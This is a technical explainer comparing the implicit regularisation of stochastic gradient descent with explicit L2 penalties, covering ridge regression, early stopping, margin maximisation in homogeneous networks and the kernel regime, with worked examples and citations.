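# Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent compared with L2 penalties

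## What are implicit regularisation and an L2 penalty?

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though nothing in the objective favours them. The best-studied example is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, along with its variants, is used to train nearly all neural networks. An L2 penalty, by contrast, is a term explicitly added to the objective to penalise large weights. Researchers have credited both with steering large networks towards "simple" solutions that also work on new data, but these are not necessarily the same solutions. Many authors call implicit regularisation "implicit bias", which can make a useful effect sound like a fault, as Sutherland remarks in *Implicit Regularization* (2023).

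### The two update rules

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. These numbers form a vector θ, which training changes to reduce the loss L(θ), the average error over the training examples.

SGD begins at a random θ and repeats one small step. It draws a random batch of B examples, works out for each the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error rises fastest), averages these gradients and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

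θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, with gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the sum runs over the batch, and the learning rate η scales the step. A small batch makes gₜ a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. If B is the whole training set, the noise disappears and the method is ordinary gradient descent. The update rule has no term for the size of the weights.

With an L2 penalty the objective becomes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the charge. The gradient of the extra term is λθ, so the step becomes

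θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ + λθₜ) = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η gₜ

Each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) and then applies the usual correction from the data, which is why the L2 penalty is also called weight decay. The shrinkage is slow. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, so the factor was 0.99995. A weight that received no gradient from the data would take roughly 14,000 steps to halve, or about 35 passes through the training set at their batch size of 128.

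An L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent only for plain SGD. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. It divides the penalty's gradient by the same number, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from this division and so shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

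A penalty also trades some accuracy on the training data for a smaller weight norm ‖θ‖, so the minimum of the penalised objective is usually not an exact fit. For this reason, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reserve the word "regularisation" for such trades and call a preference among exact fits an inductive bias. Where exact fits exist, the penalised minimum approaches the one with the smallest norm as λ goes to zero, so in that limit the penalty only selects among exact fits.

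### Why there are ties to break

A model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, fits a single training example with input (1, 1) and answer 2 exactly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. On the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) predict 1, the weights (2, 0) predict 2 and the weights (10, −8) predict 10. The training example does not determine which prediction is right, so the model's prediction depends on which weights the training procedure reaches.

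An overparameterised network, one with more parameters than training examples, is in the same position on a larger scale. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that with n parameters, d examples and smooth activation functions, the exact fits, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 numbers to predict, this zero-loss surface would have 1.6 million dimensions.

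Networks that fit the training set perfectly can differ widely in test accuracy. In 2019, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then continued from those weights with the correct labels and plain SGD. The network reached 100% training accuracy, as it did from an ordinary random start, but its test accuracy was only 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from the ordinary start. SGD had moved the weights by only about a fifth of their norm, just far enough to fit the correct labels. Adding only an L2 penalty raised test accuracy to 83.2% from the bad start and 87.4% from the ordinary one. The experiment shows that whatever implicit regularisation SGD provides can be too weak to undo the effect of a bad start, which the L2 penalty largely undid. It isn't evidence that SGD usually goes wrong, because the start was deliberately bad and ordinary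 random starts give networks of similar quality.

### How the question arose

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer and no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as the networks were made wider. Classical statistics had led people to expect networks this flexible to overfit without explicit regularisation. Adding weight decay, in runs on 2,000 training images, improved the results only slightly. The researchers suggested that the optimisation itself was leading to solutions of low complexity, and their first guess was that complexity should be measured by norm. They saw almost identical behaviour with conjugate gradient descent on the whole training set, which does not use SGD's random batches. This was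 an early hint that the noise from those batches was not the only cause.

The experiment that made the puzzle famous came two years later. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the training images random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. A small version of the Inception image network still fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Networks of this kind can therefore memorise, and with the correct labels they generalise anyway. Explicit regularisers were the obvious suspects, so the team switched them off. The test accuracies with correct labels, in per cent, were:

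| Network and data | All regularisers on | Weight decay only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.05 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.22 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84 | 67.18 | 59.80 |

The CIFAR-10 runs used weight decay and random cropping of the images as regularisers; the ImageNet run also used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Weight decay alone raised accuracy by 0.3 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 but by more than 7 on ImageNet. Even with no regulariser, accuracy on ImageNet was 59.80%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so something else was selecting good solutions. The experiment could not identify SGD as the cause, because the architecture, the random starting point and the shape of the parameter space all stayed in place.

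Later work has disputed how strange this is. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the pattern with a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, and with a high-order polynomial that has heavier penalties on its higher terms. Wilson argues that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple fits is enough to produce the pattern, and that older theory already covers this case by proving that a network that fits its data and compresses to a small file does well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such guarantees are tight only if the networks that fit are compressible under a code fixed in advance, which is an assumption about the data. Classical theory links the limited capacity of a whole class of models to generalisation, but they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation in the same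 way. Their objection is reasonable because "simple" has no fixed meaning in this literature.

### What "simple" can mean

Most theory describes implicit regularisation as a preference for simpler functions, often through norm or rank, according to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). At least six different properties go by the name:

- Small norm: ‖θ‖ is small. An L2 penalty charges for exactly this.
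- Flatness: the loss rises little when the parameters move. The usual measures are the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Much of the theory of SGD's noise concerns this property.
- Sparsity: most weights, or most of the coefficients they produce, are zero. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study linear models in which each coefficient is a product of several weights; there, training from a small starting point leads to nearly sparse solutions with no penalty at all.
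- Low rank: a weight matrix, or a product of several, responds to only a few independent combinations of its inputs.
- Large margin: the score of the correct class exceeds the best wrong score by a wide gap, after dividing out the size of the weights.
- Large volume: a great many parameter settings compute the function, so a random draw of parameters would land on it comparatively often.

These can coincide but don't have to, and none of them means that a model will work on new data. Zhang and colleagues computed the smallest-norm exact fit to MNIST with a kernel method, which is a linear model on features derived from the images. The fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets beforehand, the norm rose to 390 and the test error halved. Part of the difficulty in comparing these norms is that they belong to different sets of features,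 and a norm depends on how one describes the inputs and the model.

A preference over parameters need not be a preference over functions. The smallest two-layer network is f(x) = uvx, where u and v are weights and the input x is a single number. The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, so no data could distinguish them. Their norms are about 1.4 and 10, however, so an L2 penalty strongly favours (1, 1). A preference for flat minima has the same problem. For the training example x = 1, y = 1 and the loss ½(uv − 1)², the trace of the Hessian at an exact fit is u² + v², which is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of rescaling can make minima of deep networks arbitrarily sharp without changing what the networks compute.

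An L2 penalty on the parameters can become a preference among functions. For a linear function with slope a = uv, the quantity ½(u² + v²) is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals |a|. Once the weights are balanced, the L2 penalty is therefore λ|a|, which is proportional to the size of the slope rather than its square. Neyshabur and colleagues proved the general version for one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. They showed that an L2 penalty on both layers is equivalent to an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of absolute values, on the outgoing weights alone, provided the incoming weights of each unit have a norm of at most one. L1 penalties tend to set many weights exactly to zero, so the preference for small parameter norm becomes a preference for functions with few active units. With a different architecture, the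 same L2 penalty would produce a different preference among functions.

### Three tests of "the same solution"

With so many measures available, two training procedures can agree in one sense and differ in another. Three senses are worth keeping apart:

1. The same end point: from the same start and the same data, both procedures arrive at the same θ.
2. The same ranking: of any two candidate solutions, both procedures favour the same one, even if they come to rest in different places.
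3. The same predictions: the resulting networks give the same outputs on new inputs, whatever their parameters are.

An L2 penalty explicitly ranks exact fits by their norm, with smaller norms ranked higher. For SGD, one has to infer a ranking from the mathematics of its steps or from where many runs end. Two procedures that end at the same parameters make the same predictions, but different parameters can also give the same predictions, as in the model uvx, where the output depends on u and v only through their product. Procedures with the same ranking may still differ in both parameters and predictions, because a procedure that moves in small steps may never reach the highest-ranked candidate. Test accuracy is only a rough measure of whether predictions match, since two networks can each classify 85% of images correctly and fail on different ones.

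Networks with the same weight norm can still behave differently. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 networks with the same λ but different initial learning rates, and brought them to the same training loss and final norm. The L2-penalised loss was therefore the same for these networks, but their test errors differed.

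## Do SGD and an L2 penalty agree in linear regression?

In linear regression, SGD gives the same solution as a vanishingly small L2 penalty if it starts from zero and runs until it fits the data exactly. If it stops earlier, SGD and the L2 penalty treat strong and weak patterns in the data differently, and either can predict much better than the other on some problems. Statisticians call linear regression with an L2 penalty ridge regression, or ridge for short.

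### Why both reach the minimum-norm fit

A linear model with d weights predicts w·x and is trained on n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). We assume that d is larger than n and that the inputs are linearly independent, so many choices of w fit the data exactly. The loss on one example is ½(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient is (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the input. Each SGD step therefore adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. If w starts at 0, it stays in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

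The span of the training inputs contains only one exact fit, ŵ. If w and w′ were both exact fits in the span, w − w′ would have zero product with every training input, so it would be orthogonal to the whole span. But w − w′ also lies in the span, so it is orthogonal to itself and must be zero. Every other exact fit has the form ŵ + u, where u is orthogonal to all the training inputs. By Pythagoras, ‖ŵ + u‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖u‖², so ŵ has the smallest norm of all exact fits. With a small enough learning rate, SGD converges to ŵ. The random batches affect only the path it takes, and full-batch gradient descent converges to ŵ too.

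Ridge regression minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², which gives w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs, y lists the answers and I is the identity matrix. As λ goes to zero, this tends to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This limit is a combination of the training inputs, and multiplying it by X gives y, so it is the exact fit in the span, ŵ. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) set out both halves of this argument in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*.

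In the earlier example with input (1, 1) and answer 2, every SGD step moves the weights along (1, 1), so SGD started at zero converges to the weights (1, 1). Ridge regression gives 2/(2 + λ) times (1, 1), which tends to the same point as λ approaches zero.

SGD and an L2 penalty no longer agree when SGD starts from non-zero weights. The part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to the training inputs never changes, so SGD ends at the exact fit nearest to its start. From (4, 0) it moves along (1, 1) to (3, −1), and for the new input (1, 0) it predicts 3 instead of 1. The orthogonal part here is (2, −2), about which the training example contains no information. An L2 penalty shrinks this part to zero, so the ridge solution doesn't depend on the start. This is a simple analogue of the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which an L2 penalty largely undid a bad start. A start close to zero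 does little harm because its orthogonal part is small.

### Stopping early

When the targets are noisy, an exact fit is often undesirable, so people either use a positive L2 penalty λ or stop training early. To compare the two methods, one can split the data into independent directions, the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n. Each direction's eigenvalue s is the average squared size of the inputs along it, and measures how strongly the data constrain the weights in that direction.

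Let c be the weight along one direction, ĉ its value at the minimum-norm fit, and s the curvature of the loss in that direction. In gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, c changes at the rate s(ĉ − c). Starting from zero, c reaches the fraction 1 − exp(−st) of ĉ by time t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Ridge minimises ½s(c − ĉ)² + ½λc², so its solution is the fraction s/(s + λ) of ĉ.

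Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, matched the two by setting λ = 1/t. For t = 10 and λ = 0.1 the fractions are:

| Strength s | Early stopping | Ridge | Penalty that would reproduce early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.000045 |

Early stopping and ridge nearly agree on the weak direction. On the strong one, early stopping has recovered almost all of the fitted value, while ridge still leaves the weight 9% below it. No other way of setting λ from t would make the fractions agree at every strength. As Ali and colleagues showed, early stopping is still equivalent to a quadratic penalty, but one with a separate coefficient for each direction, s/(exp(st) − 1), given in the last column. This coefficient is close to λ for weak directions and almost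 zero for strong ones, so the equivalent penalty depends on the data.

### Which predicts better?

Despite this difference, the errors of the two methods can be close. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at time t has at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge with λ = 1/t. The error along each direction consists of signal that the method has not recovered and noise that it has fitted. Early stopping leaves a fraction exp(−st) of the signal unrecovered, which is at most ridge's 1/(1 + st). It fits more noise, but at most 1.2985 times as much as ridge. Risk measures squared error, so the bound on the risk is the square of this ratio, 1.6862.

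The bound holds for any inputs and any true weights if "risk" means the expected squared error in the weights, or in the predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved it only on average over true weights that point in random directions. This average favours ridge, because tuned ridge is the best possible estimator if the weights and the noise are also Gaussian. Tuned early stopping still has at most 1.2147 times the risk of tuned ridge under this average. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

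The two methods can also substitute for each other. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) combines them in a simulation with 40 examples and 100 weights. When the ridge penalty was below its optimum, early stopping reduced the risk to nearly that of the optimal penalty. When the penalty was at or above the optimum, early stopping did not help.

True weights don't usually point in random directions, and in many real datasets the strong directions are the useful ones. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) removed the averaging assumption. They proved that the excess risk of suitably stopped gradient descent, meaning its expected squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise, is always within a constant factor of ridge's. The constant may exceed 1.69. Their theorem assumes that the answers are a linear function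 of the inputs plus noise, that the signal is not overwhelmingly larger than the noise, that λ is not negative, and that the inputs, once rescaled, have independent components without heavy tails.

Ridge has no such guarantee relative to gradient descent, and can be polynomially worse even with the best λ. Suppose the strengths of the directions fall as 1/i² and the true weights lie mostly along the strong ones. In one such class of problems, the excess risk of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9), while for some problems in the class the excess risk of ridge falls no faster than n^(−4/5). The table above shows why. Ridge needs a fairly large λ to suppress noise in the weak directions, but the same λ also shrinks the weights along the strong ones. Gradient descent recovers the strong directions exponentially fast, so it can stop before it has fitted much noise in the weak ones.

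### SGD with a single pass

These results concern full-batch gradient descent. SGD behaves differently when it passes over the data only once, because each step uses a fresh example and the number of examples limits the number of steps. In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared ridge with one-pass SGD that has a constant learning rate and averages the second half of its iterates. They asked how many more examples SGD would need to match ridge.

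For Gaussian inputs, the answer depends on the ratio of signal to noise and on how quickly the strengths fall off. If the ratio is constant, the strengths fall no faster than 1/i, and the number of weights is at most proportional to the number of examples, SGD needs at most about log²(N) times as many examples as ridge, where N is ridge's sample size. This holds for any λ at which ridge predicts reasonably well. In some problems, though, tuned ridge needs nearly the square of SGD's sample size. Leaving constants aside, ridge would need more than 20,000 examples to match SGD with 1,000. In Zou and colleagues' example of such a problem, only the first true weight is non-zero, and the many remaining directions are about equally strong.

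The conditions on the strengths are necessary. Zou and colleagues also describe a problem with two weights, where the second input is tiny but has a very large true weight. Ridge with λ = 0 solves it because it can divide by the small strength. For SGD, the gradient along the second direction is almost zero, and a learning rate large enough to compensate would make the first direction unstable, so one pass is too short. Neither one-pass SGD nor ridge is therefore better on every linear regression problem, although SGD does nearly as well as ridge or better on the well-conditioned ones.

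### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Sometimes the minimum-norm fit already shrinks the useful weights too much, and a positive L2 penalty shrinks them further. Kobak and colleagues found signs of this in a dataset with the activity of 3,116 genes and ten chemical measurements from the livers of 64 rats. When they predicted the measurements from 50 randomly chosen genes, ridge regression had a clear optimum at a positive λ. With all the genes, the smallest λ they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and performed nearly as well as the best λ for another four.

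Kobak and colleagues traced the effect to the many weak directions in the data. An L2 penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of XXᵀ in the ridge formula. A large number of weak, unrelated inputs does almost the same, because their contributions to XXᵀ average out to a multiple of the identity matrix. They proved that as ever more random inputs of ever smaller variance are added, the minimum-norm fit approaches ridge regression on the original inputs. Real data with thousands of weak directions therefore have an implicit ridge penalty. If this penalty is larger than the best value, a negative λ can correct it by subtracting from the diagonal.

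In a simulation with 64 examples and 1,000 correlated inputs, the best λ was −150 with the penalty added to the total squared error, or about −2.3 with it added to the average. On features computed from 64 MNIST digits, the best λ was around −80 with the penalty added to the total. Both results depend on how the true weights are oriented. In the simulation, they lay along the strongest direction. Under earlier theorems, the best λ is positive if they point in random directions. Wu and colleagues don't know whether gradient descent stays within a constant factor of ridge when λ can be negative. They conjecture that it does if it can take larger steps, which make the weights oscillate while the loss still falls.

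The built-in penalty also separates gradient descent from SGD. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one useful direction of strength n^(−0.9) and at least n² useless ones with a total strength of about 1. With n examples, the useless directions act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n. Gradient descent then misses roughly n^(−0.1) of the useful weight however long it runs, and its excess risk is at least of order n^(−0.2). One-pass SGD reaches an excess risk of order log(n)/n. The gap remains even if the answers contain no noise, in which case the minimum-norm fit itself is the poor solution.

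This example needs a long, flat tail of weak directions. If the strengths fall quickly and smoothly, as in any power law steeper than 1/i, gradient descent is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor, and it can be polynomially better. Practitioners usually make several passes over the data, which is between one-pass SGD and gradient descent. Multi-pass SGD becomes one-pass SGD if it stops after the first epoch, and it approaches gradient flow as its steps shrink. With the right settings, it is therefore at least as good as either. It is an open question whether it can always match or beat the better of the two.

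### Convex problems where a penalty does not explain SGD

For other losses, gradient descent and the L2 penalty agree less closely. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with the L2-penalised solution for all smooth convex losses. With matched settings, the ratio of the two solutions' norms is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In logistic regression on separable data, where the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the largest margin, the distance between the two solutions can shrink to zero or become arbitrarily large.

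Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, asked whether some penalty, not necessarily L2, could account for what SGD does in convex problems generally. Their first construction has two weights. The loss is zero on the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, and grows with the squared distance from it, measured using the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (½, 1) instead of the identity. The zero-loss point of smallest norm is (0, 1).

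Gradient descent from the origin misses (0, 1), the zero-loss point with the smallest L2 norm. At first, this end of the half-line is also the nearest zero-loss point in the skewed distance. The skew tilts the gradient, so the weights move to the right as well as up. Once the nearest point lies in the interior of the half-line, the weights move straight up, and with very small steps they come to rest at about (0.19, 1). This can't happen in linear regression, because the exact fits form a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent with no edge, and every gradient is perpendicular to it.

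The example rules out more than the L2 norm. Dauber and colleagues paired it with a second loss, the ordinary squared distance to the line of points (α, 1), for which gradient descent does end at (0, 1). Both end points have zero loss in both problems, so a single penalty that explained both results would need to have the same value at each and no lower value at any other zero-loss point. A strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards in every direction as the L2 penalty does, can't meet both conditions because it always has a lower value somewhere between two points where its values are equal. Dauber and colleagues used rotated versions of this construction to extend the result to almost any fixed penalty.

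Even if each problem can have its own penalty, a strongly convex one can't always explain which solution SGD finds. Dauber and colleagues showed this with two loss functions on a plane. From the origin, one pushes SGD straight up and the other pushes it up and to the right. After that one step, SGD stays where it is because both functions are flat there. The full problem has about as many such planes as examples, and each example applies one of the two functions at random to a random plane. Many planes come up exactly once, so SGD's final position in each of them depends on which function was drawn. Different training sets therefore lead to solutions that are far apart but have the same loss, and a strongly convex penalty can't favour them all because it has a single minimum.

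A variant of this problem covers any penalty. With probability at least one in ten, the solutions that do at least as well as SGD's on both training loss and penalty form a set so large that choosing from it arbitrarily could lead to overfitting on some other convex problem. SGD still generalises here because each example is fresh, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true loss. A classical theorem then guarantees that, after T examples, the loss of the averaged weights is within a constant times 1/√T of the best possible, whichever solution SGD reaches.

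Adding an L2 penalty to full-batch gradient descent does not give it the same guarantee as SGD. In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) constructed convex problems where SGD gets within ε of the best loss after about 1/ε² steps, while gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴, with or without the penalty. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 steps against 10,000, leaving constants aside. The exact minimum of the penalised loss would generalise, but gradient descent has to get very close to that minimum before its solution does too. These problems are extreme because the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of examples.

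The minimum-norm result for linear regression still holds alongside the constructions by Dauber and colleagues, which don't show that SGD lacks an implicit bias. The last result shows possible overfitting on some other convex problem, so every solution in the large set may still predict well on the problem at hand. The results on penalties tailored to the problem also require a number of weights at least comparable to the number of examples. If examples far outnumber weights, every solution within a bounded region generalises, so SGD's staying inside that region is enough to explain why its solution does. Dauber and colleagues left open whether a strongly convex penalty could describe which solutions SGD reaches in that case.

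## Does a deep network trained without a penalty end at a small-norm solution?

A deep network trained without a penalty ends at a small-norm solution only in a qualified sense. In classification, the weights grow without limit, but their direction tends towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the norm for a given margin. In regression, the result depends on the size of the initial weights, and in some problems gradient descent drives every norm to infinity. Most of this theory concerns full-batch gradient descent or gradient flow, and so leaves out the random batches of SGD.

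### Linear classifiers: the norm grows and the direction settles

A linear classifier puts an input x in class +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The usual loss for an example with label y is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is always positive and falls towards zero as the score y w·x rises. If the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling that w lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training selects a point from a set of finite exact fits in regression, but can only select a direction in separable classification. The direction alone determines the predicted classes, because multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the sign of w·x.

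Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent selects. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the vector of smallest L2 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ has the largest L2 margin, which means that the boundary between the classes is as far as possible from the nearest training example. A small norm therefore reappears in the answer, as the cheapest way to achieve a given score.

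This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the scores are large, an example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−s), so an example with score 20 has about 1/22,000 of the weight of one with score 10. As the norm grows, the examples nearest the boundary supply almost all of the gradient, and w becomes a weighted sum of those examples alone, as ŵ is. The initial weights become negligible relative to the norm, whereas in linear regression the component of the initial weights orthogonal to the training inputs never changes.

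An L2 penalty selects the same direction in the limit. Soudry and colleagues cite Rosset and others, who showed in 2004 that the direction of the penalised solution tends to the largest-margin direction as λ goes to zero. With a fixed positive λ, the solution generally doesn't have the largest margin.

The agreement depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) showed that it fails for losses with sufficiently heavy tails, because distant examples keep their influence. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, favours a large margin in the L∞ norm instead.

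### Homogeneous networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended much of this to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

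To compare networks whose weights differ in size, Lyu and Li defined the normalised margin as the smallest score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. They proved that once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes. The loss then tends to zero while the norm grows without limit, in proportion to (log t)^(1/L).

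Any direction that θ approaches is the direction of a stationary point, or KKT point, of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to a score of at least 1 on every training example. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, the counterpart of a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) added a proof that the direction converges for a class of homogeneous networks that includes ReLU networks.

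Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved a stronger theorem for the penalised loss in *Regularization Matters*. If a homogeneous network can separate the data, the normalised margin of the loss's global minimum tends to the largest possible value as λ goes to zero. This is because a low loss requires high scores, and a direction with a larger normalised margin reaches the same scores with a smaller norm, and so a smaller penalty.

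Gradient descent without a penalty and a vanishing L2 penalty are thus linked to the same optimisation problem. The global minimum of the penalised loss solves that problem, but the theorem guarantees only a stationary point for gradient descent.

### Stationary points with a poor margin

In a linear classifier, every stationary point is the global optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that gradient flow also reaches a global optimum in fully connected networks without activation functions, whatever their depth. They also constructed a dataset on which gradient flow in a two-layer ReLU network, started at random, has a positive probability of approaching a point that is not even a local optimum.

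In the counterexample, one hidden unit's weights grow without limit while another's keep their starting values, so the second unit's share of the norm shrinks to zero. For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both in class +1, and the network has two hidden ReLUs. The first unit's incoming weights initially point straight up and its outgoing weight is positive, while the second unit's incoming weights point straight down. The second unit outputs zero on both inputs, so it receives no gradient, and its weights never change and add to the norm without helping to fit the data.

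The first unit has to classify both examples alone. Giving each example a score of 1 takes ½‖θ‖² = 4, whereas two units with one example each would need only 1.94. The network's normalised margin is therefore less than half the maximum. From the limiting direction, moving even a little weight to the second unit would improve the margin, but gradient flow can't do this because the second unit is inactive.

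Vardi and colleagues showed that two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights are guaranteed to reach a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example at the limiting point. Very wide networks may also be safer because their many units point in all directions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Chizat and Bach that infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth activations maximise a margin.

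### How long the limit takes

Even where the limit has the largest margin, gradient descent approaches it very slowly. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance between the directions of w and ŵ shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. If the error were exactly 1/log t, it would reach 0.1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.05 after about 490 million. Nacson and colleagues proved a rate of log t/√t for the exponential loss when the steps grow to compensate for the shrinking gradient. At that rate, ignoring constants, the error would reach 0.1 after about 8,000 steps and 0.05 after about 46,000.

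Deep networks show a similar slow drift. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, and its normalised margin was still rising at the end. It had reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and 0.0012 with one that increased as the loss fell.

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs using SGD with momentum. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of its last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 in the same period because a larger norm increases the loss on misclassified images, so using the validation loss alone to decide when to stop would have ended training too early.

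At ordinary settings, the penalised solution is also far from its vanishing-penalty limit. The scores at the minimum of the penalised loss grow roughly in proportion to log(1/λ), which is only 7.6 for λ = 0.0005. Since neither the penalised nor the unpenalised solution is close to its limit, we can infer little about how similar the two networks are from the fact that the limits agree.

### Large starting weights and the kernel regime

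What a finite run produces also depends on the size of the starting weights θ₀. If they are large, a relatively tiny change in them is enough to fit the data. Over so short a distance the network's output is almost linear in its weights:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀)

Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients ∇f(θ₀; x), one for each weight. The random start determines these features, and they stay fixed during training. This is the kernel regime, named after the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their features. In regression, the minimum-norm result for linear models applies to the change in the weights, so gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to θ₀, although the weights themselves can have a very large norm.

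In the rich regime, by contrast, the features change during training. A homogeneous network trained with the logistic loss eventually leaves the kernel regime from any finite starting weights. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) points out that the larger the starting weights, the lower the training loss has to go before this happens, so a run can easily stop while the network still behaves like a kernel method.

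Wei and colleagues proved that the difference can be large. Their inputs have d coordinates, and only the first two determine the class. These two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in class +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) in class −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are each randomly +1 or −1. A network with four hidden ReLUs can separate the classes by computing |x₁| − |x₂|.

With a small enough L2 penalty, a network at the global minimum of the penalised loss learns this problem from a number of examples proportional to d, while any predictor in the kernel regime still gets a constant fraction of inputs wrong with up to d² examples. Ignoring constants, for d = 1,000 this is a difference between thousands of examples and more than a million. The kernel's features are spread over all the coordinates, and it cannot concentrate on the two useful ones.

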